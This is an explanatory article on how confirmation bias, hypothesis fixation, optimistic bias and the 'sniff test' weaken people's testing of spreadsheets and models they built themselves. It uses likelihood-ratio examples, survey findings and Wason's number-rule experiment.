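# Confirmation bias, hypothesis fixation and optimistic bias in how people test their own models

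## What it means to test a model you built yourself

Confirmation bias is the tendency to choose, read or weigh evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis one already holds. Hypothesis fixation means keeping a first explanation and reinterpreting later results to fit it. Optimistic bias means judging a favourable outcome more probable than the evidence warrants. All three become a practical problem when the person who builds a model also tests it, as is usual with spreadsheets and common with scientific software. Builders usually expect their model to pass, and that expectation can affect which tests they run, how they read the results, how long they keep a failing explanation and when they stop testing.

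### Models and tests

A model is anything that someone builds to turn inputs or observations into outputs or predictions. Grossman (2008), in *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems*, gives a minimal example in which profit equals revenue minus cost, so inputs of 1000 and 900 give an output of 100. The UK government guide *Quality assuring analysis* counts even back-of-napkin calculations as models. The US banking agencies, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), use the word only for complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. This narrow definition suits regulators who are mainly concerned with large banks, but the broad one works better for studying bias, because people can trust a napkin calculation too much for the same reasons they trust a credit model too much.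 The broad definition also covers scientific explanations, which take conditions as inputs and yield predictions about what will follow.

In *When, why and how to test spreadsheets*, Pryor (2008) describes a test as a controlled run in which the tester enters known inputs and compares the results with what the specification requires. Reading through the formulae to look for mistakes is a review, and Pryor says a spreadsheet needs both. The equivalent test for an explanation is to make an observation whose outcome the explanation predicts.

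Verification checks whether the builder built the model as intended, and validation checks whether the model represents the world well enough for its purpose. Grossman and Özlük (2008), in *A Paradigm for Spreadsheet Engineering Methodologies*, point out that a model can pass either check and fail the other. A pension calculator that correctly implements the assumption that nobody lives past ninety passes verification but fails validation, while a sensible pension model with a mistyped cell reference does the reverse. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of 62 studies, found that scientists tend to blur the two checks because they treat the code and the theory it implements as a single thing. They run the code to assess the theory and may never look specifically for programming faults. When the output then disagrees with an experiment, they have trouble telling whether the theory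 or the code is wrong, so they can blame whichever they trust less.

### Where the right answer comes from

To call an output correct, a tester needs a test oracle, which is any means of determining what the correct output would be. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "false", because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A tester can check this by looking up the rule. For most real programs, testers have no correct answers in advance and would find them laborious to work out by hand, a difficulty that software engineers call the oracle problem.

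Correct outputs are hardest to establish for the models people most want. Scientists write some programs because nobody knows the answer yet. Grossman argues that the "true" outputs of business models are often unknowable because these models describe conceptual processes that can't be physically measured. Pryor reports that independent calculations of the expected results are rarely available for a whole spreadsheet, so she seldom runs full system tests. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, or standard of correct behaviour, because engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct.

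Testers who don't know the correct answer can still catch some errors. The software-testing site DevelopSense points out that a tester who doesn't know cos(72) still knows that 4.2 is wrong, because no cosine exceeds 1. A tester can also check that row totals and column totals agree. Another option is to build a second model and compare the two, but Grossman notes that this comparison will miss any error present in both, and that agreement on one set of data guarantees nothing about another. Building the second program separately helps less than one might hope. *Testing Scientific Software* cites an experiment which found that separately built programs can fail in the same way.

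When there is no substitute for an oracle, builders judge a model's outputs by their own expectations. *Testing Scientific Software* lists scientists' professional judgement among the oracles in use and warns that it may not be objective. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a verdict. Builders who check outputs against their own expectations can point only to the same thinking that produced the model.

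### What a pass is worth

A simple rule of probability measures how much a test result should change the tester's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance, before the test, that the model is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is right divided by its probability if the model is wrong.

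Suppose someone has built a spreadsheet to calculate the present value of a series of payments, which is what they are worth today after discounting each one for the wait. She puts the odds that the spreadsheet is right at 4 to 1, or 80%. First she looks at the total and finds it plausible. A correct spreadsheet would look plausible to her, say, 95% of the time, and a faulty one 80% of the time, because most mistakes are small. Multiplying her odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, raises them only to 4.75 to 1, or 83%.

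Now suppose she starts again from odds of 4 to 1 and uses a check that Pryor recommends. She sets the discount rate to zero, so the present value must equal the sum of the payments. A correct spreadsheet always passes. If one in four faulty spreadsheets would also pass, the ratio is 4, and a pass raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

A faulty spreadsheet can pass a test that uses a discount rate of zero, because at that rate a payment's present value doesn't depend on when it is due. A formula that discounts every payment by one year too many still gives the right sum, so the test has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 against that mistake. A builder worried about it needs another test, such as a single payment of 110 due in one year at a rate of 10%. The correct value is 100, and the faulty formula gives 90.91. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on both the test and the mistakes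 the tester has in mind.

If a model would pass a test whether it was right or wrong, the tester learns nothing from the pass, however often the test is repeated. People run such tests more readily than one might think. Pryor describes how, when a spreadsheet has no specification apart from itself, the tester derives the expected results from the formulae and then checks the formulae against those results, which makes the tests "tautologous".

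A single failure, by contrast, shows that a model is wrong if a correct model would always pass and the test itself is sound. Pryor warns that tests are sometimes unsound, which gives builders a legitimate reason to double-check a failure, but also a convenient excuse to question a result they dislike.

### Thorne and Ball's account

In *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development*, Thorne and Ball (2008) examine these biases together in spreadsheets. They divide spreadsheet work into planning, building and testing, and ask which human weaknesses affect each stage. They observe that most spreadsheet developers are not trained information-systems professionals and have no formal testing method. Any testing these developers do therefore relies on their own judgement, which Thorne and Ball argue is biased in several ways at once.

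Thorne and Ball conclude that four habits can together invalidate what little testing takes place. In optimistic bias, which they take from work by Armor and Taylor, people predict a favourable outcome because they have a stake in it. In hypothesis fixation, which they take from Fraser and Smith's 1992 catalogue of human errors, a person forms a hypothesis and then misinterprets the results to show that it was correct. Confirmation bias, which they also take from Fraser, is the tendency to test one's own work under conditions that favour a positive response. In the "sniff test", the user accepts a spreadsheet if its figures roughly match what the user expected. Thorne and Ball credit this idea to Pryor, although the phrase does not occur in her paper on testing spreadsheets.

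Thorne and Ball argue, in about a paragraph, that biases psychologists have found elsewhere should also operate when people test spreadsheets they built. They did not watch anyone test a spreadsheet, count the builders who relied on a sniff test or measure how many errors those builders missed. Their inference is plausible, but it needs checking separately for each bias, because people can make overly optimistic predictions without picking easy tests.

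Their paper treats overconfidence, being surer of one's work than its accuracy warrants, as a background condition that affects planning and building as well as testing. An overconfident developer may skip planning and testing, and never question the result.

### Five steps where expectation can enter

Thorne and Ball group the biases together because they all make people more likely to accept the model. But the biases act on different steps of the work, and each step corresponds to a different part of the odds calculation.

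| Step | What can go wrong | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting success | Optimistic bias: the builder thinks a pass more probable than the evidence warrants | Prior odds start too high |
| Choosing the test | Confirmation bias: the builder picks cases that the model will probably pass anyway | Likelihood ratio of a pass stays near 1 |
| Reading the result | Confirmation bias again, including disconfirmation bias, which is checking unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones | The builder credits a result with the wrong ratio |
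| Keeping or changing the explanation | Hypothesis fixation: the builder reinterprets bad results to fit the first explanation | Failures never lower the odds |
| Deciding to stop | The builder stops because the output was the expected one, which Grossman calls expectation bias | Too few tests, whatever their quality |

A tester can have any one of these faults without the others. Suppose a builder thinks her present-value spreadsheet has only an even chance of being correct. She tests it on last year's payments, the same figures she used while adjusting the formulae until the total came out right. She isn't optimistic, but her test is nearly worthless because she would have kept adjusting any version of the spreadsheet until it passed. Her colleague is certain that his own spreadsheet is correct, though his record falls far short of justifying that certainty. Office rules require him to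 run the single-payment test, which gives 90.91. He accepts the failure and repairs the formula, so his optimism does no harm.

Choosing a test and reading its result can be separated just as easily. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment on guessing a number rule, the participants chose the examples and the experimenter announced whether each one fitted. Fixation on a hypothesis can coexist with severe tests and accurate records. A forecaster whose model is wrong month after month may record every error accurately and blame the input data each time. Any one of those excuses might be true, but if the forecaster has an excuse for every error, no error can count against the model.

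The decision to stop testing is the hardest step to judge from outside. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the course text of an international body that certifies software testers, lists as a basic principle that nobody can test everything except in trivial cases. Every tester therefore stops somewhere, often because of a deadline. The decision is biased when the tester stops after a welcome result but would have kept testing after an unwelcome one backed by equally strong evidence.

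### The builder and the outsider

Builders know better than anyone else which formula in their model gave trouble, which assumption was a guess, and what the inputs look like at their extremes. That knowledge helps them devise tests with high likelihood ratios, and with little effort. ISTQB acknowledges that developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code. An outsider who receives a spreadsheet without a specification may have to work out its purpose from the formulae, and so end up running what Pryor calls tautologous tests.

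Builders also have more reason to expect a pass, and their confidence is partly justified. They have already removed every mistake they noticed, so high prior odds may be fair. But any mistakes still in the model are ones they did not notice. A builder who believes that payments fall at the start of each year, when they fall at the end, will use that belief both in the formula and when working out the answer by hand. The two results would agree whether or not the belief was true, so the likelihood ratio for that mistake is 1. This can happen even if the builder has no wish for the model to pass, though builders usually do.

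A builder's confidence in a model belongs in the prior odds. If the builder also uses that confidence as the oracle, the standard for judging whether a test result is correct, each passed test counts it again as though it were new evidence. An expectation from a separate source, such as last year's audited accounts, avoids this double counting.

Professional guidance asks for both kinds of tester. ISTQB expects independent testers to recognise different kinds of failure from those developers see, because their backgrounds and biases differ, and recommends several degrees of independence on most projects. The UK Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) tells analysts to check their own work but requires a different person to give formal assurance, even on quick jobs where one person may fill the other roles. The US banking agencies want challengers to have expertise, independence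 and enough standing to get the model changed. These are professional rules, not measurements of how many errors an outsider catches. Even under these rules, an independent tester may still rely on the builder's oracle. A tester who asks the builder when the payments fall, and is told "at the start of the year", will pass the faulty spreadsheet too.

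## The sniff test: accepting outputs that look about right

A builder who relies on a sniff test accepts a model because its main outputs roughly match what they expect. That expectation may come from experience, a quick calculation or last year's figures, and often the builder has never put it into words.

The 2004 work by Pryor that Thorne and Ball cite for the idea is missing from their reference list. It may be "Believing your results", another of her papers from that year, which she cites when she discusses testing. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, use "sniff test" as another name for a "gut check", meaning only a cursory look at whether the bottom-line figures are reasonable. Thorne and Ball use it to mean accepting the spreadsheet based on that look. Hardly anyone objects to the look itself, but people disagree about whether a builder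 may do no further checking.

### How common it is

Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 executives, senior managers and analysts in business, government and non-profit organisations, most of whom they reached through personal contacts. Forty-three of them (96%) used a sniff test, but only 13% used test cases. More skilled modellers used other methods as well. All 19 who did advanced modelling used the sniff test, and about a quarter of them also used test cases.

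Few of these people relied on a sniff test alone. Most organisations had four or five ways of controlling errors. In 86% of interviews the respondent said that developers reviewed their own spreadsheets, and in 73% that someone else reviewed them. But almost nobody spent even the minimum time that published guidance suggests for validation, and the interviewers had no direct evidence that any of the methods worked.

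The Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project's *Results of On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage* (2006) reports 1,597 responses, which researchers at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business gathered through seven organisations. About 17% of respondents never tested their spreadsheets. When asked to tick the methods they used, 67% chose "use common sense", 46% tested extreme cases and 43% tested for plausibility. Those percentages include people who never tested. Among the 1,310 who tested at least sometimes, the share using common sense would be about 82%. Most respondents who gave a figure spent between 1% and 10% of their time on testing.

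The answer "common sense" probably includes a good deal of sniff testing, but a respondent could also have meant checking that the totals add up. The 46% who tested extreme cases look much more careful than the 13% in the interviews who used test cases. Part of the gap may come from giving respondents a list of methods, which reminds them of things they do rarely or feel they ought to do.

*Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (Mkamanga and Thorne, 2021) surveyed staff at a water utility in Malawi with a questionnaire based on the Tuck one. Of the 71 who replied, 58% never tested their spreadsheets and 24% rarely did. Among the small group who tested, 23 people (77%) used common sense and only two tested extreme cases. *A Pilot Study Exploring Spreadsheet Risk in Scientific Research* (AlTarawneh and Thorne, 2017) surveyed 17 researchers in a neuroscience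 centre at Newcastle University. To check their spreadsheets, 40% revised their own work, about 27% used a calculator and 20% asked for peer review, while 13% did no checks. Each of these percentages represents only a few people.

Survey answers about testing are also hard to interpret because spreadsheet developers use the word very broadly, and it can include looking a spreadsheet over informally (Panko, 2007, *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*). Panko had asked a more precise question in a 2005 webcast for finance professionals, about 800 of whom answered each question. When asked how their firms tested spreadsheets that mattered to financial reporting, 73% of respondents said that they tested only some cells, and 12% said all cells (Panko and Ordway, 2008, *Sarbanes-Oxley*). Panko and Ordway take "some cells" to mean looking the spreadsheet over. That may well be fair to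 most of the 73%, but it is too harsh for a tester who carefully checks the twenty riskiest formulas.

In the interviews, the Tuck survey and the Malawi survey, more people reported using a sniff test or common sense than testing with specially chosen inputs. But the share who check at all varies widely, and most people at the Malawi utility never tested their spreadsheets. None of these studies shows how many faulty models pass a rough check.

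### Expectation bias

A sniff test also affects where people spend their remaining effort. Grossman believes that many spreadsheet users evaluate their models mainly by what he calls perceived accuracy, which is how close a model's outputs come to those the user expects.

Users who think a model's output looks inaccurate suspect a mistake and investigate, but those who think it looks accurate move on to other work, such as analysing the results, extending the model or writing the documentation. Users therefore check a model that gives expected results less than one that gives surprising results, even when both contain the same mistakes. Grossman calls this expectation bias.

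He bases the idea on observation rather than experiment. He watched students do classroom exercises and talked with them, including former bankers and consultants, and with other spreadsheet users. He also points to parallels such as laboratory work in which people's accounting judgements leaned towards the audit client's interests. Researchers have found uneven scrutiny in science too.

In interviews, Caulkins and colleagues found that people rarely inspected formulas carefully unless they had noticed a discrepancy, which offers some support. One respondent said, "Formulas are only examined in depth if there's a reason." Panko and Ordway describe similar behaviour in a laboratory, where people building spreadsheets often typed a formula they were unsure of and then checked whether the result seemed right. Neither study measured how much less people check results they expect. To measure this,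 researchers would have to give builders the same faulty model, with outputs that either matched or contradicted their expectations, and record how long they spent on it.

### Diagnosis bias

A surprising output may come from a mistake, or it may be what Grossman calls a business insight, something true about the business that the user had not known. Ideally, the user would investigate without deciding in advance which it is. In Grossman's experience, users often guess first and then look for what they expect to find. He calls this diagnosis bias, but notes that little is known about how users investigate such surprises.

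Suppose a spreadsheet suggests that a firm's smallest customers are its most profitable. One manager treats this as an insight and starts to plan a new sales strategy, without checking whether the model includes the cost of small deliveries. A colleague assumes it is a mistake and changes inputs and formulas until small customers look unprofitable again, then stops. Either manager could be right about the result, but neither has checked the rest of the model.

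Grossman objects that the second manager stops debugging once he has fixed a mistake, without verifying the model. This works well enough if there was only one mistake. If there were several, he may leave the others in place, and he may add a new one while debugging. Diagnosis bias is weaker than hypothesis fixation because the user may still change his mind. Grossman says debugging sometimes convinces a user that the model was right and the surprising result was real.

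Caulkins and colleagues found that organisations often fixed only the error they had discovered, although 40% also checked the associated processes for related errors. They also heard of analysts who tried different values for uncertain inputs and settled on those that "made sense", perhaps because those values gave the conclusion the analysts preferred. When builders adjust inputs in this way, the output looks right because they chose inputs that made it look right.

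### A repair that makes the answer worse

A small investment appraisal shows how the two biases can combine. A project costs 4,000 now and earns 1,250 at the end of each year for five years, less 100 a year for maintenance. Its net present value is what those yearly amounts are worth today, minus the cost. At a discount rate of 8%, a payment of 1 at the end of each of the five years is worth about 3.993 today, so

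net present value = yearly net income × 3.993 − 4,000

The correct yearly net income is 1,150, which gives a net present value of 592. The builder has forgotten maintenance and mistyped 1,250 as 1,160, so his spreadsheet shows 632. He expected about 1,000, so he looks for a mistake, finds the typing error and corrects it. The spreadsheet now shows 991, and he stops looking, although maintenance is still missing.

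| Version of the spreadsheet | Yearly net income | Net present value shown | Distance from the expected 1,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built, with both mistakes | 1,160 | 632 | 368 | 40 |
| Typing corrected, maintenance missing | 1,250 | 991 | 9 | 399 |
| Maintenance included, typing still wrong | 1,060 | 232 | 768 | 359 |
| Both mistakes corrected | 1,150 | 592 | 408 | 0 |

The builder's correction increased the error about tenfold, from 40 to 399, while moving the output to within 9 of what he expected. The correction was right, but the two mistakes had almost cancelled each other out, so removing either one alone was bound to make the answer worse. He went wrong by stopping there because the output looked about right.

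If he had noticed the missing maintenance first, he would have seen 232, which was even further from his expectation, and would presumably have kept looking until he found the typing error as well. The result would then have been 592, still well short of 1,000, and he might have kept looking for a third mistake that didn't exist. If he had typed 1,250 correctly in the first place, he would have seen 991 and investigated nothing.

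His expectation probably came from the same understanding of the project as his spreadsheet. Five years of income discounted at 8% are worth about four years' income today, so a quick mental sum gives 4 × 1,250 − 4,000 = 1,000. Because that sum also leaves out maintenance, comparing it with the spreadsheet's result can reveal the typing error but not the omission.

Whether the final error matters depends on the decision. If the builder only needs to know whether the project is worth more than it costs, he will reach the same answer with 991 or 592. If he must choose between this project and another worth 800, he will pick the wrong one.

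### What a pass is worth

The odds rule gives a rough estimate of how informative a sniff test is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being sound, and that 90% of sound models and 50% of faulty ones look right to their builders. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and raises the builder's confidence from 50% to 64%. The test is worth doing because it takes only a few seconds, but a model that passes still has a 36% chance of being faulty.

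Now suppose the builder drew his expectation from the model or from the assumptions behind it, as in the investment example. More faulty models will look right, because the same mistakes affect the expectation. If 85% of faulty models look right, the ratio falls to 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and a pass raises confidence only to 51%. The percentages are illustrative, but in general a rough check loses value as the expectation depends more on the model.

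With repeated use, people can come to judge a model's output against its earlier outputs, so a mistake present in both will look normal. Several analysts told Caulkins and colleagues that they were certain their spreadsheets contained no errors because they had used them successfully many times. The same study describes a large non-profit organisation that for several years calculated return on investment with a faulty worksheet, which affected contracts worth about $10 million.

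In *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets*, O'Beirne (2009) warns of "getting the answer you expect instead of the correct answer". He adds that when a comparison with expectations raises no questions, the test has given no information. That is true only when the ratio is 1. A pass with a ratio of 1.8 gives some information, though much less than builders are likely to take from it.

The assumption of even odds fits some published error rates but not others. Caulkins and colleagues cite a review of a dozen studies in which an average of 46% of spreadsheets contained errors, which is close to even. The audits that Panko and Ordway collected found errors in 94%. If a spreadsheet starts with a 6% chance of being free of errors, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 raises that chance to only about 10%.

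However, many of those errors may be too small to matter. Panko interviewed two professional spreadsheet auditors, whose data suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". Yet one accounting firm counted only errors of at least 5% in a bottom-line figure and still found them in 91% of the spreadsheets it audited. Because these estimates differ so much, a builder needs to decide how large an error would matter before using published error rates as a prior.

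The share of faulty outputs that look right is also uncertain. The method LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) used in *When calculators lie* could help to measure it. They programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to certain problems, 15% too high in their first study, and recorded whether students reported suspicion, overrode the answer or repeated the calculation. They call their work a demonstration of "uncritical calculator usage". The students had not built the calculator, so attachment to their own work did not affect the results.

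Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, worry about plausible errors in spreadsheets that people build with AI. They cite benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 in which language models often gave plausible but incorrect results on complex spreadsheet tasks. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, which would justify higher prior odds that a result is correct. But if the remaining mistakes still look plausible, passing a sniff test adds little evidence that it is.

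The same arithmetic shows when expectation bias is a reasonable habit. In the first set of figures, 10% of sound models and 50% of faulty ones look wrong, so a surprising output lowers confidence that the model is sound from 50% to 17%, while an expected one raises it to 64%. A builder with one free hour should spend it on the surprising model. The mistake is to treat 64% as certainty and not check the model that looked right at all. When the builder has drawn his expectation from the model, even the case for checking the surprising one first is weak, because in the second set of figures confidence is 40% after a surprising output and 51% after an expected one.

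### When a rough check is enough

Panko and Ordway call looking over results for reasonableness a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little or nothing for the illness. They still recommend it because it is simple and takes little effort. They object only to treating it as sufficient.

A rough check is good at catching large errors of scale, sign or unit. Suppose the builder in the investment example had typed 12,500 instead of 1,250. His spreadsheet, still without maintenance, would have shown about 45,900. Adding the initial cost instead of subtracting it would have given about 8,990, and entering the discount rate as 8 instead of 8% would have given a loss of about 3,840. Someone expecting 1,000 would notice any of these. If a sound model looks right 90% of the time and one with such an error only 5% of the time, a pass favors the sound model by 18 to 1. But a pass is still almost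 no evidence that the builder remembered maintenance.

Organisations do catch some errors this way. Thorne and Collins describe how Sutter County in California received about $105 million of state education money in 2026 instead of $25 million, because a row had shifted in the spreadsheet used to distribute the funds. The county noticed the windfall and returned it. But in 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, so the estimated distribution to shareholders was off by about $2.6 billion, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had already promised. Thorne and Collins analysed 121 publicly reported failures. We can't tell from their collection how often rough checks work, because mistakes that are caught quietly usually don't make the news.

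Grossman argues that some models don't need to be very accurate. A manager who would otherwise rely on gut feeling may benefit from an inaccurate model if it gives a broad view of the options. Someone who only needs to know whether an investment's return is well above or well below a target can tolerate a large error. A government analyst told Caulkins and colleagues that she sometimes had only half an hour to prepare a spreadsheet, and that having it on time mattered most, even though errors sometimes came to light later.

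A significant minority of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed defended the sniff test more broadly. They accepted that it would miss some errors but believed it would catch any large enough to affect a decision. They also stressed that people combine a spreadsheet with their own experience and other information when making decisions, so a wrong number doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. That last point is reasonable, but their confidence is weak evidence that the check works, because people can't report errors they never discovered.

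Another interviewee had found a modelling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board. A reference to a blank cell had removed a significant part of the analysis, yet the result had passed many sniff tests. Panko and Ordway explain that people would probably notice a large error in a familiar task such as budgeting, though even a small percentage error can cost a great deal. In a new situation, such as buying another company, even a large error can survive because nobody has a good idea of what the answer should be.

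Rough checks are therefore easiest to defend for familiar, low-stakes or exploratory work, but people don't always limit them to that. At least eight of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed described important spreadsheets that received less review than ordinary ones because the work was confidential, the decision was urgent or a senior executive had done the analysis alone.

### Making a rough check stronger

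The easiest improvement is to write down the expected figure, and the range that would count as agreement, before seeing the output. Without a written figure, a builder who sees 632 can persuade himself that he expected something between 500 and 1,000. Suppose that a written range reduces the share of sound models that pass from 90% to 85%, and the share of faulty ones that pass from 50% to 30%. The likelihood ratio for a pass rises from 1.8 to 2.8, so a pass now raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 74%.

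Writing down an expected result of 1,000 would not have helped the builder in the investment example, because 991 falls within any sensible range around it. He needed an expectation that didn't come from his own idea of the project, perhaps one based on the accounts of a similar project that had already run for five years, which would have included maintenance. He could also have written down an expected figure for each kind of income and cost, which might have reminded him of what he had left out.

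*Leveraging User Profile and Behaviour to Design Practical Spreadsheet Controls* (2011) recommends adding "check cells" to a spreadsheet. These hold figures from a separate source, which the user compares with the spreadsheet's own. They also let reviewers start from an independently derived answer instead of the builder's. Thorne and Collins make a similar recommendation and give the example of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, which sent a customer A$10.5 million instead of the intended refund. Nobody noticed for seven months because no check compared the two amounts.

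Some checks use the model's own structure instead of an outside figure. *Self-Checks In Spreadsheets* (Colver, 2010) describes fourteen groups of them, including whether a balance sheet balances and whether the sources of funds match their uses. Colver warns that the balance-sheet test is valuable only to the extent that the builder has calculated the elements independently. The final group tests whether the outputs meet the participants' requirements, such as repaying loans on time. This comes closest to a sniff test, since it passes when the model gives the answer the people behind the project want.

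These improvements do little if the builder uses them only when an output looks odd. To counter expectation bias, Grossman recommends following the same verification procedure however accurate the outputs seem. That procedure could include designed tests like Pryor's or an independent rebuild. For diagnosis bias, he advises users to confirm the model is accurate enough before they try to explain a surprising result. He admits this is difficult, particularly when a model only has to be roughly right.

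## Confirmation bias in the choice of tests

A builder who wants to go beyond a quick check must choose which cases to run. The best-known evidence that people choose badly comes from a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to students in 1960. Many psychologists concluded from it that people avoid evidence against their own ideas. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that the students' method is often good, and that Wason had designed a puzzle in which it was bound to fail.

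### Wason's number puzzle

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment with 29 psychology undergraduates, tested individually. The experimenter told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each set, and after each one he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to use as few sets as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, he said so, and they carried on for up to 45 minutes.

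The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", but the numbers 2, 4, 6 suggest something narrower, such as even numbers or numbers that go up by two. A student who believes the rule is "up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that it fits. Every other set that goes up by two will fit as well, because its numbers are also in increasing order.

Six students announced the right rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before their first announcement, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Ten of the 22 got the rule right at their second attempt, but nine announced at least two wrong rules.

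Wason also counted how often a student's sets contradicted a reason the student had given, for that set or an earlier one, and divided this by how often the sets agreed with a reason. The ratio averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 never tried a set that contradicted any of their reasons.

The gap is large, but one of the groups has only six people, and a high ratio doesn't mean that a student was trying to refute anything. One woman who solved the puzzle in nine minutes started with even numbers going up by two, then tried even numbers going up by four, any rising even numbers, and finally any rising numbers. Every set she wrote fitted the reason beside it. Her later sets contradicted her earlier reasons because she kept changing her mind about what might matter.

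Wason considered whether students gave wrong answers because they just wanted to end the session, but they seemed highly motivated and were surprised to be wrong. They might also have assumed, from the number puzzles people meet in tests, that only one rule could fit. Neither explanation works for the nine who announced a second wrong rule, because by then they knew that announcing a rule didn't end the session and that more than one rule could fit. The request to use as few sets as possible may have discouraged some students from testing further, which would make them look more careless than they were.

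### How one student failed

A 19-year-old first-year student tested the theory that each number is two more than the last, first with 1, 3, 5, then with 16, 18, 20 and 99, 101, 103. All three sets fitted the rule, and she announced that it was a progression of two because "these numbers can hardly have any other connection".

Her first set was a good test of one rival idea, because learning that 1, 3, 5 fitted the rule eliminated "even numbers". But none of the three sets could separate "up by two" from "increasing". All three fit both rules, so each answer had a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

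When the experimenter said she was wrong, she tried 1, 5, 9, which fitted, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Told that this was also wrong, she tried 6, 10, 14, then 7, 11, 15, then 2, 25, 48, and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule in different words. Wason saw three students restate a rejected rule like this and compared it with magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on the way someone pronounced it.

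Her last four sets were 7, 9, 11; 11, 12, 13; 12, 9, 8; and 77, 75, 71. The first two again had equal steps. The other two departed from her rule by having unequal steps, but they also went down. The experimenter told her that they didn't fit, as her rule predicted, and she couldn't tell whether the uneven steps or the falling order was responsible. She gave up after 45 minutes. A rising set with uneven steps, such as 2, 4, 7, would have refuted her rule at once.

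### Klayman and Ha's objection

Wason took his standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to falsify their hypotheses. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, point out that this advice can mean two things. It can mean looking for the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, as Popper recommended, or testing cases where the hypothesis predicts that the property of interest will be absent. They call a test of the second kind a negative test, and they call it a positive test when the hypothesis predicts that the property will be present. In Wason's puzzle only negative tests can falsify "up by two", so the two kinds of advice agree, but in other situations they can conflict.

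Which kind of test can falsify a hypothesis depends on how the cases that fit the hypothesis overlap with the cases that fit the true rule. The table shows the five possibilities, keeping "goes up by two" as the hypothesis and changing the true rule.

| Position of the hypothesis | True rule | Can a positive test falsify it? | Can a negative test falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the true rule | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits |
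| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Surrounding the true rule | Consecutive even numbers, rising | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | No |
| Entirely separate | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6, 4, 2 fits |
| Identical | Goes up by two | No | No |

The first row describes the situation of Wason's students. The fourth could not apply to them, because they knew that 2, 4, 6 fitted both the rule and their hypothesis. In the last row, the person has found the right answer but can't prove it by testing, unless there are few enough cases to check them all.

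Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which row applies to their situation. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual advertising would work, the manufacturer can run successful commercials for years without discovering that magazine advertisements would have worked too. If only prime-time commercials work, it will discover its mistake by running commercials at other hours, but will learn nothing from experiments with radio. If humour is what sells, the manufacturer would learn that it was wrong from a serious commercial that fails or a funny radio spot that succeeds.

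### Which test is more likely to find the mistake

A tester who doesn't know how the two sets overlap can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Suppose an insurer has a model that flags claims as fraudulent. Let p(t) be the share of all claims that are fraudulent and p(h) the share that the model flags. Investigating a flagged claim is a positive test, and z+ is the chance that the claim turns out to be honest, which falsifies the model's prediction. Investigating an unflagged claim is a negative test, and z− is the chance that the claim turns out to be fraudulent.

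Unflagged claims make up 1 − p(h) of the total, so the fraud the model misses is z− × (1 − p(h)) of all claims. The rest of the fraud, p(t) − z− × (1 − p(h)), must lie among the flagged claims. Dividing that by p(h) gives the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, and z+ is whatever remains:

z+ = 1 − [p(t) − z− × (1 − p(h))] / p(h)

which rearranges to

z+ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z− × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

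If 10% of claims are fraudulent, the model flags 10%, and 5% of the unflagged claims are fraudulent, then z+ = 1 − 1 + 0.05 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.45. The insurer has a 45% chance of finding an error if it investigates a flagged claim, but only a 5% chance if it investigates an unflagged one.

Suppose that 80% of a bank's borrowers repay and that its model predicts repayment for 80%, but 40% of the borrowers the model rejects would have repaid. Here z+ = 0.4 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.1, so a negative test is four times as likely to expose an error as a positive one.

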